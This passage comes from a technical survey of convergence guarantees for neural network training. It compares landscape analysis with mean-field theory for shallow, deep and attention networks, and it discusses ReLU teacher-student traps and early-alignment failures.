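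The output is linear in V, so V acts as an outer weight and A as inner weights. For example, if the tokens are numbers and the context is (0, x), the head computes Vx/(1 + e^(−Ax²)), which is a sigmoid neuron in A. A layer with many heads is therefore a wide shallow model, so its loss is convex in the distribution of heads and the escape-region argument applies.

Petit and colleagues prove that if the distribution of heads starts sub-Gaussian with full support and converges in W2, its limit is a global minimum. The theorem covers squared error and cross-entropy and allows a finite training set. The outer weight V has one row for each output and one column for each token entry, so it is a vector unless tokens and outputs are single numbers. When it is a vector, the theorem requires the strong condition described earlier, that |g|² has a non-degenerate maximum for each non-optimal distribution.

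A less restrictive condition would have to control heads with very large A, which in the limit pick the token with the highest score. Petit and colleagues prove that softmax heads approach this limit uniformly over all directions of A when the contexts have a bounded continuous density. But for one matrix of rank 1 and a smooth density, the gradient multiplied by the size r of the matrix grows at least like log r, whereas the proof for bounded activations would need it to converge.

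The model also simplifies attention by training A directly. Real attention layers train two matrices Q and K with A = KᵀQ, which adds another product of weights and limits the rank of A when Q and K have fewer rows than columns. The theorem does not cover this factored form or the residual connections, normalization and feed-forward layers of a transformer.

Other results for attention do not prove optimality. Huan and Yuan derive a Wasserstein gradient flow for a simplified causal attention layer and study when it converges to the set of stationary distributions, which need not be optimal. Petit and colleagues describe this work as the closest to their own.

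### One layer with a fixed context, and many layers

Liu and Herty treat the tokens as a distribution too, so their theory couples a distribution of tokens that changes with depth to a distribution of heads that changes during training. Their global convergence result covers a single layer trained with noise and weight decay, where the context is one fixed distribution of tokens and the output is the average token after the layer. This output is a constant plus an average over the heads, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution of heads. If the Gibbs distributions satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with a uniform constant, the free energy approaches its minimum exponentially fast, by the same proof as for shallow networks with noise.

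Several features limit this result. The context never changes, so the layer learns only one output vector. The convexity argument would still hold with many contexts, because the output for each is an average over heads. To guarantee the inequality, Liu and Herty propose weight decay strong enough to make F′(μ) plus the decay term strongly convex in a head's parameters. That function then has a single lowest point. Without noise, an optimal distribution has all its mass at the lowest points, so under this condition all heads would be identical and using more than one would bring no improvement.

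The proof also assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz in Q, K and V on the whole parameter space. But at Q = 0, the second derivative with respect to Q and V grows in proportion to K, so no single Lipschitz constant works. Petit and colleagues train A instead of Q and K partly because the factored form can violate their growth and Lipschitz bounds.

When a continuous-depth transformer uses the same distribution of heads at every depth, the loss is not convex in that distribution, even in a simple linear analogue. If the layers together multiply their input by e^p, where p is an average over neurons, the loss for input 1 and label 4 is (e^p − 4)²/2. Its second derivative at p = 0 is −2, so it is not convex, but its only critical point, p = log 4, is a global minimum.

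Liu and Herty's theorem for the deep model is therefore local. Its proof follows the one for lazy training, except that a small initial loss, rather than a large α, keeps the heads from moving far. Let λ_0 and Λ be lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel at the start, and let L_K bound how much the kernel changes per unit of W2 distance. If the initial loss is at most of order λ_0⁴/(ΛL_K²), the loss shrinks to zero at least as fast as e^(−λ_0t).

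With λ_0 = 0.1 and Λ = L_K = 1, the limit on the initial loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the theorem applies only when training starts almost at the solution. It covers one context with squared error and assumes that zero loss is attainable and L_K is finite. Barboni, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré proved a local theorem of this type for deep transformers earlier in 2026.

### Noise that keeps the kernel well conditioned

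*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* gives a global convergence guarantee for finite feedforward networks of any fixed depth, without requiring a small initial loss or weights that stay near their initial values. It uses the standard parameterization, in which the output has no width-dependent factor, and adds weight decay and Gaussian noise at constant temperature τ to gradient flow on the squared error. The activation must be smooth with σ(0) = 0, and it must be bounded in the last hidden layer. Tanh can be used in every layer, and GELU in all but the last hidden layer. The inputs must all have the same norm and be separable by random first-layer neurons, but the labels can be any bounded numbers.

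The second law of thermodynamics enters through a fact about random processes with a stationary distribution. Their divergence from that distribution never grows. (From here on, n again counts training examples.)

1. The weights start from a Gaussian, and the strength of the weight decay is such that noise and decay alone would leave this Gaussian unchanged. With the loss included, the stationary density is the initial density times e^(−F_m/τ), up to a constant.
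2. Because the divergence from the stationary distribution never grows, the weights cannot concentrate where they were extremely unlikely to start. An event with probability δ at the start has probability of at most order δ^(cτ) at any later time, for some constant c.
3. At the start, the chance that the tangent kernel is badly conditioned is exponentially small in m/(n log n). By step 2, it stays small throughout training if m is much larger than n/τ.
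4. While the kernel is well conditioned, the loss falls at a rate proportional to m/n. Noise and weight decay push it back up by a bounded amount, so it settles at a positive floor.

The expected loss thus falls exponentially to the floor, at a rate that does not depend on τ. This is an advantage over proofs that use logarithmic Sobolev inequalities, whose rates slow exponentially as the noise weakens. Here weaker noise requires a wider network instead of longer training. With one hidden layer the floor is of order nτ, so a low loss needs τ below 1/n and a width of about n². For deeper networks the floor is of order n²τ and the width about n³. With 1,000 examples and all constants equal to 1, each hidden layer would have a billion neurons, and two neighbouring layers would share 10¹⁸ weights. Earlier proofs for stochastic gradient descent on deep networks needed widths of n¹⁷ and n²⁴, but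 the noiseless proof for pyramidal networks needs a width of only n², in a single layer.

For networks with one hidden layer, turning the noise off after a suitable time lets gradient flow reach zero loss with probability close to 1, if n is large and d is much smaller than √n. No one has yet proved the corresponding statement for deep networks.

Stronger noise could not reduce the required width for arbitrary labels. A separate theorem shows that the training and population losses agree for large n if 1/τ grows more slowly than n. The population loss cannot be low with random labels, so in that case the training loss cannot be low either.

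The proof does not require the weights to stay near their initial values, but it does not show that the network learns features. It relies on training preserving a good property of the random initialization, and it works equally well for any labels. In an experiment with one hidden layer, the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights changed direction substantially under noise. This is evidence against purely lazy training, but only for a shallow network.

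The proof fails under mean-field scaling. The floor then contains a term of order (nmτ)², which is small only if 1/τ is larger than nm. But Step 3 requires m to be larger than n/τ, so m would have to be larger than n²m, which is impossible.

### Which architectures have a proof

| Architecture | Approach | Main assumptions | Claim proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feedforward, one layer of about n neurons, pyramidal tail | landscape | analytic, strictly monotone activation; distinct inputs; squared error | almost all local minima are global |
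| Same shape, about n² neurons in the wide layer | lazy training | weights stay near their start | gradient descent reaches zero empirical loss at a linear rate |
| Feedforward, fixed depth, width about n³ | tangent kernel with noise | smooth activation, bounded in the last hidden layer; separable inputs | expected empirical loss falls exponentially to a small positive floor |
| Three layers, infinite width | mean-field | independent initial weights; weights converge | the limit is a global minimum |
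| Any depth, infinite width | mean-field | correlated, diverse initial weights; bounded activation; weights converge | the limit is a global minimum |
| Infinitely deep and wide residual network | mean-field with tangent kernel | well-conditioned kernel at the start | local convergence only |
| One softmax attention layer, infinitely many heads | mean-field | initial distribution with full support; non-degenerate maximum of \|g\|²; convergence in W2 | the limit is a global minimum |
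| One attention layer, one fixed context | mean-field with noise | convex loss; weight decay; uniform logarithmic Sobolev inequality | free energy converges exponentially to its minimum |
| Transformer of continuous depth, infinitely many heads | mean-field with tangent kernel | well-conditioned kernel; very small initial loss; squared error | loss converges exponentially to zero |

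## Where the two approaches disagree about the same network

For networks with one hidden layer, landscape analysis and mean-field theory start from almost entirely different assumptions and prove different claims about reaching a global minimum.

| | Landscape analysis | Mean-field theory without noise | Mean-field theory with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | finite; at least d for quadratic activation | infinite; also finite beyond an unknown width | infinite; also finite, with an error bound |
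| Scaling | irrelevant | factor 1/m | factor 1/m |
| Activation | linear or quadratic; ReLU only in special cases | neurons differentiable and homogeneous, at least in the outer weight | smooth and bounded |
| Data | any training set; Gaussian inputs for ReLU | inputs with a density for ReLU and sigmoid | any |
| Starting point | almost any | neurons in every direction | any density with finite free energy |
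| Noise | none, or small pushes for a time bound | none | Gaussian noise at every step, plus weight decay |
| Convergence | follows if the weights stay bounded | assumed | proved, at an exponential rate |
| Claims proved | no spurious minima, at a realistic width; from almost every start, any limit is a global minimum; polynomial time if the saddles are steep enough | any limit is a global minimum | training converges to the minimum of the free energy, possibly in exponential time |

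Both approaches have results about ReLU students that learn from ReLU teachers, and some of these results appear to contradict each other.

### Whether width changes the landscape

In Huang and colleagues' simulations with 17 teacher neurons, adding one or two student neurons made training much more likely to reach the global minimum. Safran and colleagues attribute part of such gains to minima turning into saddles. But Mei and colleagues write that the landscape "remains essentially unchanged" as the network grows, provided that m is much larger than d.

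The two sides mean different things by "landscape". Safran, Huang and their colleagues study the critical points of F_m and the curvature at those points. Mei and colleagues mean the lowest value of F_m and how the loss changes during training, both of which hardly depend on m once the network is wide enough. Results about these do not locate any critical point of F_m. Mei and colleagues state that they do not prove that F_m has a unique local minimum or that its local minima are close together.

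The infinite-width limit can be described as merging stationary points that correspond to similar distributions. For example, the 17! (about 3.6 × 10¹⁴) global minima of a student with 17 neurons all correspond to the same distribution.

The claims also concern different widths. The teacher vectors of Huang and colleagues are orthogonal, so d is at least 17, and students with 17 to 19 neurons have at most two more neurons than d. The mean-field error bounds are uninformative at these widths, so success can rise steeply up to about this width and level off beyond it without contradicting them.

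The two approaches also initialize the weights differently. In the landscape papers, the student is a sum of ReLU neurons without the factor 1/m. Since σ(mz) = mσ(z), a sum with weights w_j equals a mean-field average with weights mw_j. This rescaling preserves every critical point and its type, so both conventions have the same spurious minima. But Huang and colleagues start with weight vectors of length about 1, which correspond to mean-field neurons of length m. As the width grows, these initializations do not approach any fixed distribution μ_0, and the mean-field limit does not describe them.

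### How much the starting point matters

The theorem that gradient descent avoids strict saddles holds for almost every initialization, while the noiseless mean-field theorem requires the initial neurons to cover every direction. The saddle theorem treats the whole network as one point in m(d + 1) dimensions and requires that point to be drawn from a distribution with a density. The mean-field condition concerns how the neurons within a single network are spread.

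The saddle theorem applies to a network whose neurons all start in a tiny ball, as long as the starting weights are drawn at random from a density. Training will then almost surely avoid strict saddles, but it can still end in a spurious minimum. Starting the neurons close together is therefore safe when the landscape is benign, but the ReLU teacher-student landscape is not benign.

Mei and colleagues prove a mean-field counterpart of the saddle theorem. Suppose that a stationary distribution μ has a positive fraction of its neurons at one position θ*, and that the Hessian of F′(μ) there has a negative eigenvalue and no zero eigenvalue. Suppose also that F′(μ) is lower at any other neurons than at θ*, and that the regions where it is slightly lower than at θ* have compact boundaries. Then no flow that starts from a bounded density converges to μ. As with ordinary saddles, the intuition is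 that only neurons on a surface of zero volume could settle at θ*.

Stable positions can still trap the flow. This happened in the two-Gaussian task with the dipping activation (d = 320, Δ = 0.5), where training succeeded or failed depending on the variance of the initial weights. The activation is −2.5 for negative inputs, falls to −4 at 0.5, climbs to 7.5 at 1.5 and then stays flat. The initial weights were Gaussian with standard deviation κ/√d, with κ = 0.1 in one run and 0.4 in the other.

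In 320 dimensions, the length of such a weight vector typically differs from κ by only about 4%. The neurons therefore start almost exactly on a sphere of radius r = κ. In the limit of large d, the loss of a network whose neurons all have length r is

F = ¼(q(1.5r) − 1)² + ¼(q(0.5r) + 1)²,

where q(s) is the average of σ(sG) for a standard Gaussian G. As long as the lengths stay equal, training simply moves r downhill on this curve.

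| Length r | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss F | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

The curve peaks near r = 0.2. Neurons that start at length 0.1 shrink to zero, and the network then outputs −2.5 for every input. Its loss is about seven times that of a network that always outputs 0. Neurons that start at length 0.4 grow to about 2.1 and separate the classes almost perfectly.

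The short neurons shrink because w·x rarely exceeds 0.5 for them, so only the falling part of the activation matters. Longer weights would push the output further below −2.5, which is already too low for both classes.

Mei and colleagues' theorem for this task requires a monotone activation and an initial loss below that of a network that always outputs 0. The failing run violates both conditions, but so does the successful run. The main premise of Chizat and Bach that fails here is homogeneity. The initial neurons are formally spread out enough, because a Gaussian distribution includes neurons of every length and direction, although fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ start beyond the peak. Even those neurons could not prevent the failure, because without an outer weight none can contribute more than 7.5 to the average.

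Landscape analysis leads to the same conclusion about the failing run. If all weights are zero, a small change to one neuron lowers the output on about half of the inputs, and the output is already too low. The loss rises at first order, so this point is a spurious local minimum at every width.

### ReLU networks that stop early

The two-Gaussian failure needed an unusual activation, but ordinary ReLU networks with trainable outer weights can fail too. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves this for a family of data sets with three examples each. One has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1, and each input vector has a second entry equal to 1 to act as a bias. Two ReLU neurons can fit these labels exactly, for example σ(0.1 − x) + σ(10x/9).

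The student is a plain sum of neurons with initial size of order λ/√m, which is equivalent to size λ under mean-field scaling. Each neuron starts with |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖. If λ is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on m, gradient flow converges to a network that agrees with the best linear fit on the three inputs. In the example this network outputs 0.7 everywhere and has a loss of 0.09, however wide it is. Training goes through three phases:

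1. **Alignment.** While the weights are small, the output is close to zero and the residuals are close to minus the labels. The neurons' directions then change much faster than their lengths. Every neuron with a positive outer weight turns towards the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels, which is (0, 2.1) in the example, unless it is inactive on all three inputs and never moves.
2. **Growth.** The aligned neurons are active on all three inputs, so together they act as a single linear neuron. They grow until they reach the best linear fit. The neurons with negative outer weights stay small.
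3. **Standstill.** The residuals are now −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, so F′(μ)(a, w) = a·g(w) with g(w) = −0.1[σ(w·x_1) − 2σ(w·x_2) + σ(w·x_3)]. The bracket is never negative, because σ is convex and x_2 is the midpoint of x_1 and x_3. A new neuron with a negative outer weight therefore cannot lower the loss. One with a positive outer weight and w = (1, 0) could, since g(w) = −0.09, but no such neuron is left.

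The mean-field proof fails here because the neurons are not differentiable, so they are not guaranteed to still cover every direction at a finite time. With ReLU and a finite training set, the gradient jumps as soon as a neuron becomes active on an example. Neurons that are barely active on x_3 therefore turn at full speed, and none stay behind. With a smooth activation or inputs drawn from a density, the speed would fall continuously to zero at the edge of the inactive region, and a few neurons would stay behind. The signed-square parameters of Chizat and Bach do not help, because they remove only the discontinuity at w = 0. Wojtowytsch's theorem does not apply, because it excludes finite training sets.

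If |a_j| > ‖w_j‖ for every neuron at the start, training ends at a local minimum. If some neurons start with |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, they may end at zero, which makes the final point a saddle. If some neurons start with |a_j| < ‖w_j‖, some outer weights change sign during alignment, the neurons keep covering every direction, and training on the three examples reaches a global minimum. On a harder data set, however, training from such a start also failed to reach a global minimum. The trained network was equivalent to one with five neurons, although the data required eight.

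More data can make this failure more likely. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) train on n noisy examples of a linear function β·x, which two ReLU neurons can represent as σ(β·x) − σ(−β·x). They assume that the inputs are symmetrically distributed and stay away from the hyperplane β·x = 0, and that the outer weights start at least twice as large as the inner ones. If the initial weights are small enough and n is at least of order d³ log d, then with high probability training converges, at any width, to a difference of two ReLU neurons, each the least-squares fit to one half of the data.

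The proof shows that when the number of samples n is large enough, every active neuron ends up nearly aligned with one of two directions. This is because the gradient that turns a neuron differs from its population value by about √(d log n/n), and the population gradient allows neurons to align in only two directions.

Experiments suggest that the result does not depend on the special assumptions. With d = 5, Gaussian inputs, an ordinary Gaussian initialization and 10,000 neurons, the network fitted the noisy labels perfectly for small n but not beyond about 3,000 examples. The share of neurons whose cosine similarity with the least-squares direction exceeded 0.9 in absolute value rose from 31% at n = 500 to 91% at n = 5,000. Beyond that threshold, the test loss was close to the noise level, while it was much higher for networks that fitted the noise.

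Whether such a run counts as a failure depends on which loss is meant. Training comes close to the linear function β·x, which is the global minimum of the population loss, but it does not reach the global minimum of the empirical loss, which requires fitting the noise. This does not contradict Wojtowytsch's theorem, because the theorem concerns inputs with a density.

Boursier and Flammarion also report similar results for GELU, which is smooth, so a lack of differentiability cannot explain every case. The theorems for smooth activations give no bound on the width or training time needed, so these networks may have been too narrow or trained too briefly for the infinite-width result to apply.

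### Traps at every width

Wojtowytsch's theorem appears to cover the two-input model in which Zimmermann and colleagues found a trap at every width from 3 upward. Its regular-value condition holds for two inputs. The theorem also requires bounded inputs, and although Gaussian inputs are unbounded, they give exactly twice the loss of inputs spread uniformly over the unit circle, which are bounded. For an infinitely wide student with a suitably spread initial distribution, the loss therefore tends to zero if F′(μ_t) converges.

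The two results are compatible because they apply to different starting points. Chizat and Bach prove the analogous result for finite networks with differentiable neurons, and they stress that the width and the training time can go to infinity in any order. But their theorem requires the starting neurons to approach a distribution that covers every direction. A student placed in the trap has neurons in only three directions, and adding copies of those neurons adds no new directions, so it violates this condition even at infinite width.

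Some conclusions about the probability of reaching the trap are firmer than others:

- **Proved.** For m = 3 the trap is a strict minimum that attracts all nearby starts, so a Gaussian start ends there with positive probability.
- **Conditional.** If the infinite flow converges and finite ReLU students follow it, the probability of ending in the trap tends to zero as the width grows. Chizat and Bach proved that finite networks follow the flow only for differentiable neurons.
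- **Unknown.** For m > 3 the minimum is flat, and Zimmermann and colleagues do not show that a positive share of starts reaches it. There is also no bound on how quickly that share shrinks with width.

The simulations by Huang and colleagues fit the conditional statement, since spurious minima remained at m = 19 but few runs ended in one. However, the simulations used a different teacher, so they do not measure the probability of reaching this trap.

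The order of limits does matter for leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. Boursier and Flammarion note that their three-example failure also occurs with this activation at any fixed width m, if λ is below a threshold that depends on m. They argue that if λ is fixed and the width grows, some neurons align so slowly that every direction stays covered, and training reaches a global minimum. With ordinary ReLU, the threshold does not depend on m, so taking the width to infinity does not prevent the failure.

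### Success on real data

Some targets, such as parities, are hard to learn, so neither approach can guarantee success in polynomial time at polynomial width without an assumption about the target. For these targets, the landscape can have flat saddles that take superpolynomial time to escape, and the mean-field guarantee holds only with a superpolynomial training time T or width.

For example, the theorem of Mei and colleagues for training with noise needs a width of at least order D·e^(CT), where D is the number of parameters per neuron and C is a constant. The proof suggests that T is in general at most exponential in D, which would make the required width doubly exponential in D. Mei and colleagues note that one can construct problems for which T is constant and others for which it is exponential in D. The theorem applies to both kinds but gives no way to distinguish them.

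Mean-field theory has assumptions that single out easier problems, such as the symmetry of the two-Gaussian task or a low information exponent. But these assumptions apply to inputs and labels with a known formula, and it is unclear how to check them for photographs or text.

Boursier and Flammarion also question whether training on real data usually reaches a global minimum of the empirical loss. It often does in classification, but much less often in regression. They cite experiments on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and on transformers that learn new tasks from examples in their input. In both cases, networks fitted small training sets exactly, but on larger sets they stopped doing so and generalized better as a result.

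Their theorem does not directly explain these cases. For images with 3,000 entries, d³ log d is about 2 × 10¹¹, far more images than most datasets contain, and the experiments show the switch at much smaller n. Boursier and Flammarion leave open whether the cause is early alignment, the instability of global minima under large gradient steps, or something else.

### The unused neuron

The proofs in both approaches test whether the loss can still fall by adding a neuron that contributes nothing yet. In the ReLU teacher-student model, a short calculation shows that a suitable neuron always exists. Suppose the student is at a critical point with loss F_m, and let r(x) be its output minus the teacher's.

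1. Lengthening a student neuron slightly does not change the loss at first order, so E[r(x)σ(w_j·x)] = 0 for every j. The product of r and the student's output therefore averages to zero.
2. The teacher's output is the student's output minus r, so its product with r averages to −E[r²] = −2F_m.
3. The teacher's output is the sum of its k neurons. Writing F′(v) for E[r(x)σ(v·x)], this gives F′(v_1) + … + F′(v_k) = −2F_m.

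If the loss is positive, F′ is therefore at most −2F_m/k for at least one teacher neuron. Growing an unused student neuron in that teacher neuron's direction would lower the loss. In the trap of Zimmermann and colleagues, the values of F′ for the three teacher neurons add up to about −0.008. At the spurious minimum that Safran and Shamir found for six teacher neurons, the six values add up to about −0.05.

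This neuron comes from the initial distribution in mean-field theory, where homogeneity lets it grow, and from the structure of the network in landscape analysis. For example, having more than d quadratic neurons makes one of them redundant.

For ReLU networks with at least three inputs, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that a local minimum with an unused neuron has zero loss. The neuron can turn slightly and then grow with either sign, so F′(u) must be zero for every direction u close to its own. As a function of direction, F′ is analytic except at the directions of the student and teacher neurons and their opposites, so it is also zero wherever a path from the neuron's direction can reach without crossing one of these exceptional points. With three or more inputs, paths can go around the points, so F′ is zero in all directions, including the teacher's, and the loss is zero. With two inputs,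 the directions form a circle, and the exceptional points cut it into separate arcs. The argument then needs further steps, which Zimmermann and colleagues complete only for networks with a skip connection and a teacher with non-negative outer weights.
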